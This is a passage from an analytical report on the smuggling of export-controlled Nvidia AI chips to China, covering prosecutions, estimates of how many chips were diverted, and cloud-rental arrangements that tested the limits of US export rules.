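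An inspector in a warehouse can count the boxes, open a few, and compare the serial numbers with the seller's list. The dummies could pass these checks if there were enough of them and their stickers matched the list, because a serial number identifies a server only while the sticker stays on the right machine. Switching the servers on would have exposed the dummies, but nobody expects a boxed server to be running. The missing data center therefore helped the alleged scheme in a second way, since an inspector in a working data center could have asked to see the servers run.

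It isn't clear how well the deception worked. The August audit may have been compromised anyway if the auditor was "friendly". The Justice Department says the defendants staged the dummies to try to pass the December inspection, but doesn't say whether the officer was fooled. The indictment followed three months later. The case is stronger evidence that people will go to great lengths to fool an inspector than that they usually succeed. Both visits took place months after the April and May shipments, so even a perfect inspection could have discovered the loss but not prevented it.

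The announcements don't explain what first drew investigators to Company-1. On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to one count of obstruction and three of conspiracy, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The court set his sentencing for September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. Chang has not appeared in court.

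### Insiders in Taiwan

The Taiwanese case also involves employees who allegedly helped buyers get around their own companies' controls. It became public in May 2026, when prosecutors sought to detain three people over forged export documents (The Next Web, *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports*). On August 24, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people, including a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor (Focus Taiwan, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China*, 2026; ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). The accused also include an employee of Chief Telecom.

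Prosecutors say that the group smuggled 74 servers to China. Of these, 50 went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan, and the remaining 16 went directly, according to figures in The Korea Times (2026). The servers contained B300s, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100. Authorities seized another 56 servers at Taiwan's border, or 43 percent of the 130 servers in total. The share of smuggled servers stopped in general is probably much lower, because this figure counts only servers that investigators already know about.

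In a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2026), prosecutors said the defendants colluded to get around strict internal export controls at Nvidia and Super Micro, of which they were "fully aware". Compliance staff usually depend on salespeople for information about customers. If a sales manager at the builder and the head of the distributor tell the same false story, compliance staff appear to have two separate sources for it.

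The prosecutors said that shipping the servers to China in breach of US controls is not a crime in Taiwan. They charged forgery and breach of trust instead, and are asking for five years in prison for the Nvidia manager, whom they call the core figure (The Next Web, *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China*, 2026). If the employees had sold the same servers to the same buyers with honest paperwork and their employers' consent, those charges would have had no basis, but US law would still have forbidden the sale.

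Singapore has a similar limitation. It doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to a seller in Singapore. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Singapore charged four companies with making false representations about servers from Dell and Super Micro, and seized S$56 million in assets. In November prosecutors added charges against the director of another company over 917 servers. These prosecutions are separate from Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed.

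### What investigators know about Megaspeed

Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. That is nearly twice what Company-1 spent at Super Micro. An earlier New York Times investigation put the sum at about $2 billion and reported allegations that Megaspeed had sent the chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

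The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. If both are correct, Megaspeed may have kept buying from server builders or resellers for another eight months, or received earlier orders. Nvidia's list prevents sales through those companies only if they follow it too.

Three governments began investigating separately:

- The United States started in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.
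- Singapore's police and customs service started in February 2025, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.
- Malaysia's police started in April 2025. They are examining whether traders used the country as a transit hub.

On June 24, 2025, BIS inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with the company's agreement. Singapore learned only then that the United States was interested in Megaspeed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The American investigation had begun in 2024.

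The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police want to know whether they then left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. The ministry says the police couldn't rely on those declarations and needed records from the countries the servers came from and ended up in. The police asked Super Micro, which had supplied servers, for help and got limited cooperation. From July 2025 they repeatedly asked the US authorities to help. In November 2026 the ministry said it had still received little information about the company.

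An inspector in Malaysia can count the servers in a building, but can't tell whether any are missing without a complete list of what Megaspeed bought. The purchase records are split among the sellers, mostly in other countries.

Megaspeed denies any illicit trade and says that inspections by American and Malaysian officials, and by Nvidia, found no wrongdoing. Outsiders can't test this yet because the company has not disclosed how many chips it owns or what BIS examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. On November 12, 2026, it said it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory. If the firm compares that inventory with the sellers' sales records, it could show whether chips are missing, but not whose programs had run on the remaining chips.

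Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, but the trade ministry has said it has not cleared the company or its Malaysian subsidiary.

Who controlled Megaspeed is also in question. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, was its chief executive and, according to the Singapore ministry, one of its key controllers. In February 2026 the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to charge her over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in the country since it began.

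BIS announced on November 23, 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies, with a presumption of denial for every license application. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't say in the rule that any diversion took place. In early December the Commerce and Justice Departments were still conducting a criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

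### Which statement was false

In all four cases, prosecutors allege that chips physically went to China or were on their way there. None of the cases is mainly about a buyer that hid its parent company, or about chips that stayed where they were supposed to be but served a forbidden user. This may partly reflect what is easiest to prove. An inspector can in principle discover that a server is missing, and renting out a server's computing power to a Chinese company was often legal until November 2026.

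| What was false, or may have been | Case | What the papers or the people involved claimed | What investigators say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the end user | Operation Gatekeeper | The chips were for a user in the United States and, in a later order, for a Thai AI company. | The buyer of the first baseboards was in Shenzhen. Hsu pleaded guilty. |
| Identity of the end user | Janford Realtor | A Florida real estate company was buying the chips. | The company was a front for customers in China. (Alleged) |
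| Identity and location | Super Micro | Company-1 would use the servers and was storing them in its warehouses. | Servers had gone to China, and dummies had taken their place. Sun pleaded guilty; the case against Liaw is pending. |
| Location | Taiwan | Forged export documents concealed where the servers were going. | 74 servers went to China, most of them through Indonesia. (Alleged) |
| Location | Megaspeed | The servers were going to Malaysia. | Investigators are checking whether the servers moved on from there. |
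| Ownership or control | Megaspeed | Huang played down her role in the company. | Singapore's police call her one of its key controllers, but have not charged her. |
| Use | Megaspeed | The company says that it complies with US rules. | Press reports allege that its chips served Chinese customers. No agency has announced a finding. |

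## How many chips have been diverted, and how well is this known?

No government or company has published a complete count of the AI chips that have reached China in breach of US rules. The most detailed public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. The median in actual chips is about 466,000.

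Epoch AI made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate sellers and one from evidence of chips on sale in China, and then combined them.

### From twelve cases to a total

The estimate from the sellers' side starts with twelve cases that prosecutors or reporters made public, excluding attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro's sales to Company-1 account for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the documented total.

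Both numbers are at the high end of what the evidence supports. The Super Micro entry includes all $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought, not just the $510 million worth in the indictment. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors also say "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. The Megaspeed entry counts the roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips left unaccounted for. According to press reports, the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may be in China, but some may have been in storage. In 2024 a US official found Nvidia equipment still in boxes at a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*.

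With only the $510 million for Super Micro and nothing for Megaspeed, the documented count would fall from 282,000 to about 59,000.

Epoch AI allows for this doubt. In its model, between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it divides by the share of all diversion that it thinks has come to light, for which its median is 25%. The model repeats the calculation many times with random values from each range. A single calculation with middle values shows roughly how it works. It uses 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other ten cases:

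192,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 614,000

The full model gives a median of 530,000 for this side, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing one value at a time in the simplified calculation shows which assumptions matter most:

| Assumption | Values tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diversion that has come to light | 80% or 10% | 190,000 or 1,540,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that went to China | None or all | 440,000 or 790,000 |
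| Accuracy of the reports | 61% or 94% | 470,000 or 720,000 |
| Company-1's servers that went to China | Half or all | 500,000 or 730,000 |

Nearly all of the range in the estimates comes from uncertainty about what share of diverted chips has been discovered, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median for this share partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments. Its upper limit is 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the lowest total in the table to about 260,000.

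The model also applies one detection rate to schemes of every size. This may inflate the result, because a buyer of $2.5 billion of servers is harder to hide than a trader with a few dozen chips. Dividing by 25% in effect assumes that for every chip in the Company-1 scheme, three others have gone unreported. But a long time passed between the first holds on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so even a very large scheme can stay out of public view for a while.

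The 25% includes schemes that investigators discovered only after the chips had arrived and the reseller had been paid, so it is not the probability of detection that a dishonest reseller would weigh before making a false declaration.

### The market inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so traders there advertise openly and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adding an allowance for chips that never pass through this market.

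Sales per vendor are the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI's usual range is 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a nearly 60-fold spread. One seller told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips, while many sellers found by the Wall Street Journal had only dozens. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the sellers' side. It acknowledges that averaging raised the median and narrowed the range. The combined estimate's lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either original estimate. Some narrowing would be justified if the two estimates were independent, but five of the twelve cases provide evidence for both, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from Company-1.

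Other estimates are similar, but they share methods and data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using several sources, it estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI took its method for the Chinese market largely from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is only weak confirmation.

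The Information made a larger allegation in November 2026, reporting that a network around Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Mint reported that the $7.5 billion includes $4.6 billion of chips that Megaspeed imported and another $2 billion that went through a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix. If the total counts everything Megaspeed imported, it is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 chips that Nvidia cataloged at Megaspeed's sites.

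Even if the allegation is correct, it wouldn't necessarily add 240,000 to Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of diversion is unreported, so its total may already include a newly reported case.

### The share of China's computing power

According to Epoch AI, the documented cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate of diverted chips gives:

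660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives about 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top, so smuggling may have been either a secondary source of chips for China or its largest source.

These percentages also depend on how much computing power China's own chips provide. Measured by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not match real performance. If Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest, diverted Nvidia chips provide a larger share of the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

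### Purchase records and trade data

In September 2026 C4ADS (2026) published an investigation that arrived at far smaller numbers. It searched Chinese government procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips reach China:

- **Purchases by universities and research institutes.** They bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts that went through little-known companies. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.
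- **Shipments through third countries.** C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Hidden ownership.** C4ADS examined Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and found that its beneficial owners may have ties to China.

The $4.6 billion is the value of Megaspeed's imports, not of chips known to have been diverted. Excluding those imports, C4ADS counted about $15 million worth of chips, less than half a percent of the value of Epoch AI's two largest cases. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention. Its procurement data cover about six months of purchases by public institutions, so they wouldn't normally include a private company's purchases through a broker. C4ADS did not adjust for chips it couldn't see, and it considers its findings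 almost certainly too low.

Some of its evidence also has innocent explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so a shipment from Taiwan through Vietnam may have gone there for testing. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, so a few transactions can dominate a count this small.

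Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. But the records don't show whether the chips arrived, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

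Comparing two countries' customs records of the same trade, known as mirror data, can reveal much larger flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

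Smugglers have more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, which would produce a gap of this kind. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as electric components. If the servers had left the country, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports.

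Mirror data can't prove that the missing exports were controlled chips, because customs categories for servers can include ordinary machines. Two countries may also classify the same goods differently, or disagree about whether goods that only passed through a free-trade zone came from Malaysia. If smugglers misdeclare servers to customs in both countries, no gap appears in the data. The Malaysian gap is still a useful check on Epoch AI's estimate because it doesn't depend on indictments or on what traders told reporters.

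A surge in one country's imports is weaker evidence of diversion than a gap, because it can have other causes. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia amid increased Nvidia AI*. Malaysia was building data centers at the time, and buyers wanted their chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

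Sanctions on Russia raised the same problem after 2022. Western exports to countries such as Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, which are in a customs union with Russia, rose as direct exports to Russia fell. One way to separate evasion from ordinary growth is to compare sanctioned goods with similar goods that remained legal. If exports of the sanctioned goods rise much faster, local demand is a less likely explanation. This comparison is harder for AI chips, because demand for AI servers has grown so quickly everywhere that no uncontrolled product makes a good benchmark.

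### Nvidia's denials

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. He also argued that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle in large numbers, saying that a Blackwell system "is nearly two tons". Nvidia's refusal to repair restricted products should make diverted servers harder to keep running.

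The argument about weight is weak because smugglers don't have to hide the servers. In the known cases, they mostly sent them as ordinary freight with false papers, and an airline can carry a two-ton crate regardless of its declared contents. Nvidia's chips also come in much smaller machines than the system Huang described, including eight-chip servers.

At least one of the large systems seems to have reached China. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan filings in which a company at a Shanghai data center had offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for 96 million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the serial number to a sample unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says it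 had obtained the necessary permits and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

The filings don't show how well the rack runs, and a lack of repairs may make diverted servers less reliable or shorten their working life. But a bank accepted the rack as security, so it presumably expected the rack to keep some value without Nvidia's help. Chinese buyers have also paid well above the manufacturers' prices for diverted chips.

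On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia still says it never knowingly diverted chips and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any.

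The public evidence doesn't contradict the claim about Nvidia's knowledge as a company, although Taiwanese prosecutors have charged one of its managers. The lack of proof about Megaspeed is weaker evidence. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Nvidia couldn't carry out some inspections of shipments. He has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, which he did not report to Nvidia's board, so there is good reason to want an independent count.

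Shipping records obtained by the New York Times show that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, months after Nvidia began blocking sales to Megaspeed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Nvidia has not explained why the hardware arrived despite the block. The Times also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

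### How much leaked, and how much the rules deterred

There is strong evidence that chips were diverted on a large scale despite the export controls. Even the narrower count of 59,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes Megaspeed and most of Company-1's servers, would fill more than 7,000 eight-chip servers, though some of the cases it includes are still unproven allegations. It is much less clear whether the true total is closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million.

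None of these figures measures how well the rules work overall, because there is no record of the chips that Chinese companies wanted but failed to get. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be half of the chips the rules were supposed to keep out if the rules stopped purchases of another 660,000, but only about a tenth if they stopped purchases of 6 million.

Prices suggest that the rules deterred some buyers. Epoch AI reports that diverted chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could easily get the same chips legally. Costello likewise concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages without cutting off the Chinese military's access. However, a distributor quoted in the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* saw no shortage and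 compared the trade to a seafood market. These accounts may be compatible, because traders who can pay the premium may find plenty of chips while a university with a fixed budget cannot afford them.

Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI. China's share is harder to interpret because, although the controls probably contributed to the difference, so did American technology companies' enormous spending and the Chinese government's efforts to steer buyers toward domestic chips.

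Diversion also depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. Nvidia had sold China almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules, before the United States restricted its sale in April 2025. Over roughly the next three months, more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reportedly entered China illegally. When the United States relaxed the restriction in July, gray-market demand seemed to fall, at least at first. Some diverted chips therefore probably replaced legal purchases, so a rise in smuggling after the rules tighten doesn't mean China ended up with more computing power.

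Epoch AI's total also excludes chips that stayed outside China while Chinese customers rented their computing power.

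## How can a restricted company get computing power when every document is true?

In the cases prosecutors have brought, somebody allegedly lied about who would use the chips or where they would go. But a Chinese company could also use advanced Nvidia chips without anybody lying, because the rules restricted some buyers and transactions but not very similar ones. A listed company could hold a stake in an unlisted one that bought the chips. A company that couldn't legally buy the chips in any country could rent time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. Companies and their lawyers widely treated such rentals as lawful until November 2026, when BIS announced that some rentals had needed a license since 2023.

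### Listed companies and their unlisted relatives

An Entity List entry doesn't automatically cover a company's separate subsidiaries, a principle BIS calls the "legally distinct" standard. If a listed Chinese server maker registers a company in Singapore and owns every share, the listing doesn't cover the Singapore company.

The Singapore company is still barred from acting as a front for its listed parent, but BIS only "encourages" a seller that knows of the connection to find out whether the goods will end up with the parent. Whether the purchase was lawful depends on what the subsidiary does with the goods after the seller has been paid.

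Some companies used the standard openly. SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition firm on the list since 2019, bought hardware through subsidiaries that the US rules didn't cover, according to *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

BIS concluded in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that its earlier standard was too weak. Listed companies could keep registering new companies, and BIS had to publish another rule each time it wanted to list one. BIS replaced that standard with a 50 percent ownership rule, but has since suspended the new rule. Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* warns that unlisted subsidiaries remain well placed to buy on behalf of a listed parent.

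The headquarters test closes much of this gap for the most powerful chips. The Singapore company in the example has an ultimate parent in China, so since November 2023 it has needed a license for an H100 whether or not BIS has listed anyone. The legally distinct standard now matters mainly for weaker chips and other components, and for companies that the headquarters test doesn't cover, such as an American company in which a listed Chinese firm holds a minority stake.

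Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, may be such a company. Its history begins with Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, which is majority-owned by a Chinese province. In March 2023 BIS listed Inspur Group for seeking American technology to make military supercomputers. The listing didn't cover an Inspur subsidiary that Intel and others had been selling to, and BIS took two more years to list some of the subsidiaries, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*.

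Soon after the 2023 listing, the sign outside Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Times that Aivres used the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur. The Times calls Aivres a subsidiary, but PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent company, and Aivres doesn't publish its ownership.

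The Entity List restrictions would probably not have applied to Aivres even if Inspur had owned all of it. BIS states in its FAQs that the list includes no US persons, a term that normally covers companies organized in the United States, and the suspended ownership rule applied only to foreign affiliates.

From April 2024 through February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, more than twice what Company-1 bought from Super Micro. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips and related equipment. The customers included Megaspeed and data centers that serve the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres, which did not respond to the Times' request for comment.

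The Times also describes shipments by other parts of Inspur's network that would be harder to defend. Inspur's foreign subsidiaries supplied a Malaysian manufacturer, which sent unlabeled servers to Maginfra, a government-owned company down the street from Inspur's headquarters. Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The trade records list prices but not the chips inside. If the servers contained advanced Nvidia chips and nobody had a license, the shipments were ordinary diversion and the legally distinct standard would not excuse them.

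BIS can also list a subsidiary without listing its parent. The companies it listed with Megaspeed included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but not Alibaba itself. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

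Aivres also supplied the best-documented rental deal. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes how the Wall Street Journal traced the chips:

1. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres in California. This was a domestic sale, so it needed no export license.
2. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. This was an export, but BIS was not then enforcing a license requirement for Indonesia, and Indosat was not on the Entity List.
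3. Indosat installed the racks in Jakarta and rented their computing power to INF Tech. No chip changed hands.

INF Tech couldn't have bought the 2,304 chips itself without a license, even for delivery to Jakarta, because its headquarters is in Shanghai. It got access to them as a tenant instead, in a deal that lawyers considered legal. The racks stayed in Indonesia and only data and results had to travel, although PC Gamer described the chips as having made their way to China.

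Nobody in this account had to invent a customer or hide a destination. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, which bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations. INF Tech says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said foreign customers face the same checks whether they are American or Chinese.

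### Why renting looked lawful

The EAR control goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated computing power as a service. In October 2008 a company asked BIS about "cloud computing" and "grid computing", in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. BIS concluded in an advisory opinion on January 13, 2009 that the EAR didn't apply to the service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

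BIS returned to the subject in later opinions, including one that restated the 2009 finding in a case about an online store where customers use programs in the cloud without downloading them. DeButts (2014), summarizing three of these opinions for a legal audience, added the main qualification that the provider must not export controlled software or technology along with the service.

These opinions predate the chip controls by years and concern only the rental, not whether an exporter needs a license to send chips to a data center that plans to rent them to a restricted company. But the October 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rental, and in 2025 BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited it. By then companies had been renting for some time. iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition firm on the Entity List, was paying other companies for access to A100s, and the lawyers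 of an unnamed US provider believed the controls didn't limit cloud computing.

In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which supports tighter controls, called restrictions on renting the chips through the cloud "non-existent".

### How large the practice grew

In a small, early example from 2024, Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 servers with H100 chips. His company put the servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them, according to NDTV's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

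By 2026 the deals were much larger. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), also citing the Journal, reports that ByteDance was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, again in servers from Aivres. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, it would provide:

36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 H100-equivalents

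This project would equal about a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips diverted to China through 2025. The House committee also cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers to access Nvidia chips.

In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The figure is good evidence that Chinese demand helped build the industry there. It doesn't mean that Chinese companies use 65% of Johor's advanced AI chips, because data center capacity also supports ordinary servers for shopping, video and storage, and some tenants may lease space and power for their own machines.

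Companies don't have to report rented computing power to customs, so no trade record shows how much of it Chinese companies used. Chip imports give only an indirect sign. According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, as companies there built data centers to serve China. Some of the imported chips served local customers, and others may have gone on to China.

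In 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi models on high-end Nvidia chips, also in Thailand, and had narrowed the gap with its American rivals as a result, according to Karan Mahadik of The Indian Express. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. If Moonshot was one of many tenants in an independent data center, the arrangement resembled others that lawyers considered legal, but if a Thai company bought the chips on Moonshot's instructions and with its money, the case is much closer to a forbidden purchase.

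### What "for an entity" means

The headquarters test in the October 2023 rule applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The dispute is about how much "for" covers.

On the narrow reading, chips are for the company that receives and uses them. Aivres shipped the racks to Indosat, which kept and operated them, so the export was for Indosat.

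BIS gave a broader reading in its introduction to the remote access rule, writing that an export is also "for" a restricted company if somebody makes it on that company's behalf. In BIS's two examples, the restricted company is either the direct or indirect purchaser or the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center, with more than 50% of its computing capacity. BIS added that the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to the final recipient or end user. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that companies that have broken the requirement should turn themselves in.

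The readings give different answers in several common arrangements:

| Arrangement outside China | Narrow reading of the 2023 rule | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company receives chips at its own data center in Malaysia. | License required | License required |
| A Malaysian company buys and operates chips, but a Chinese company is the real purchaser. | No license required | License required |
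| A Chinese company rents 60% of a Malaysian data center's computing power. | No license required | License required |
| A Chinese company rents 40% of it. | No license required | No license required on this ground |

BIS has a reasonable argument from ordinary English. If a Malaysian company buys servers because a customer in Beijing has ordered all the servers' computing power, most people would say it bought them for that customer. The purchaser example is especially natural, since a license requirement would achieve little if a restricted company could avoid it by paying someone else to place the order.

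The rest of the 2023 rule is less helpful. Its opening summary, which describes how BIS would review license applications, refers to items "destined to" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. BIS could argue that it chose "for" elsewhere because it wanted a broader word. A data center could reply that BIS was thinking of companies that would receive chips, and used "for" and "destined to" interchangeably.

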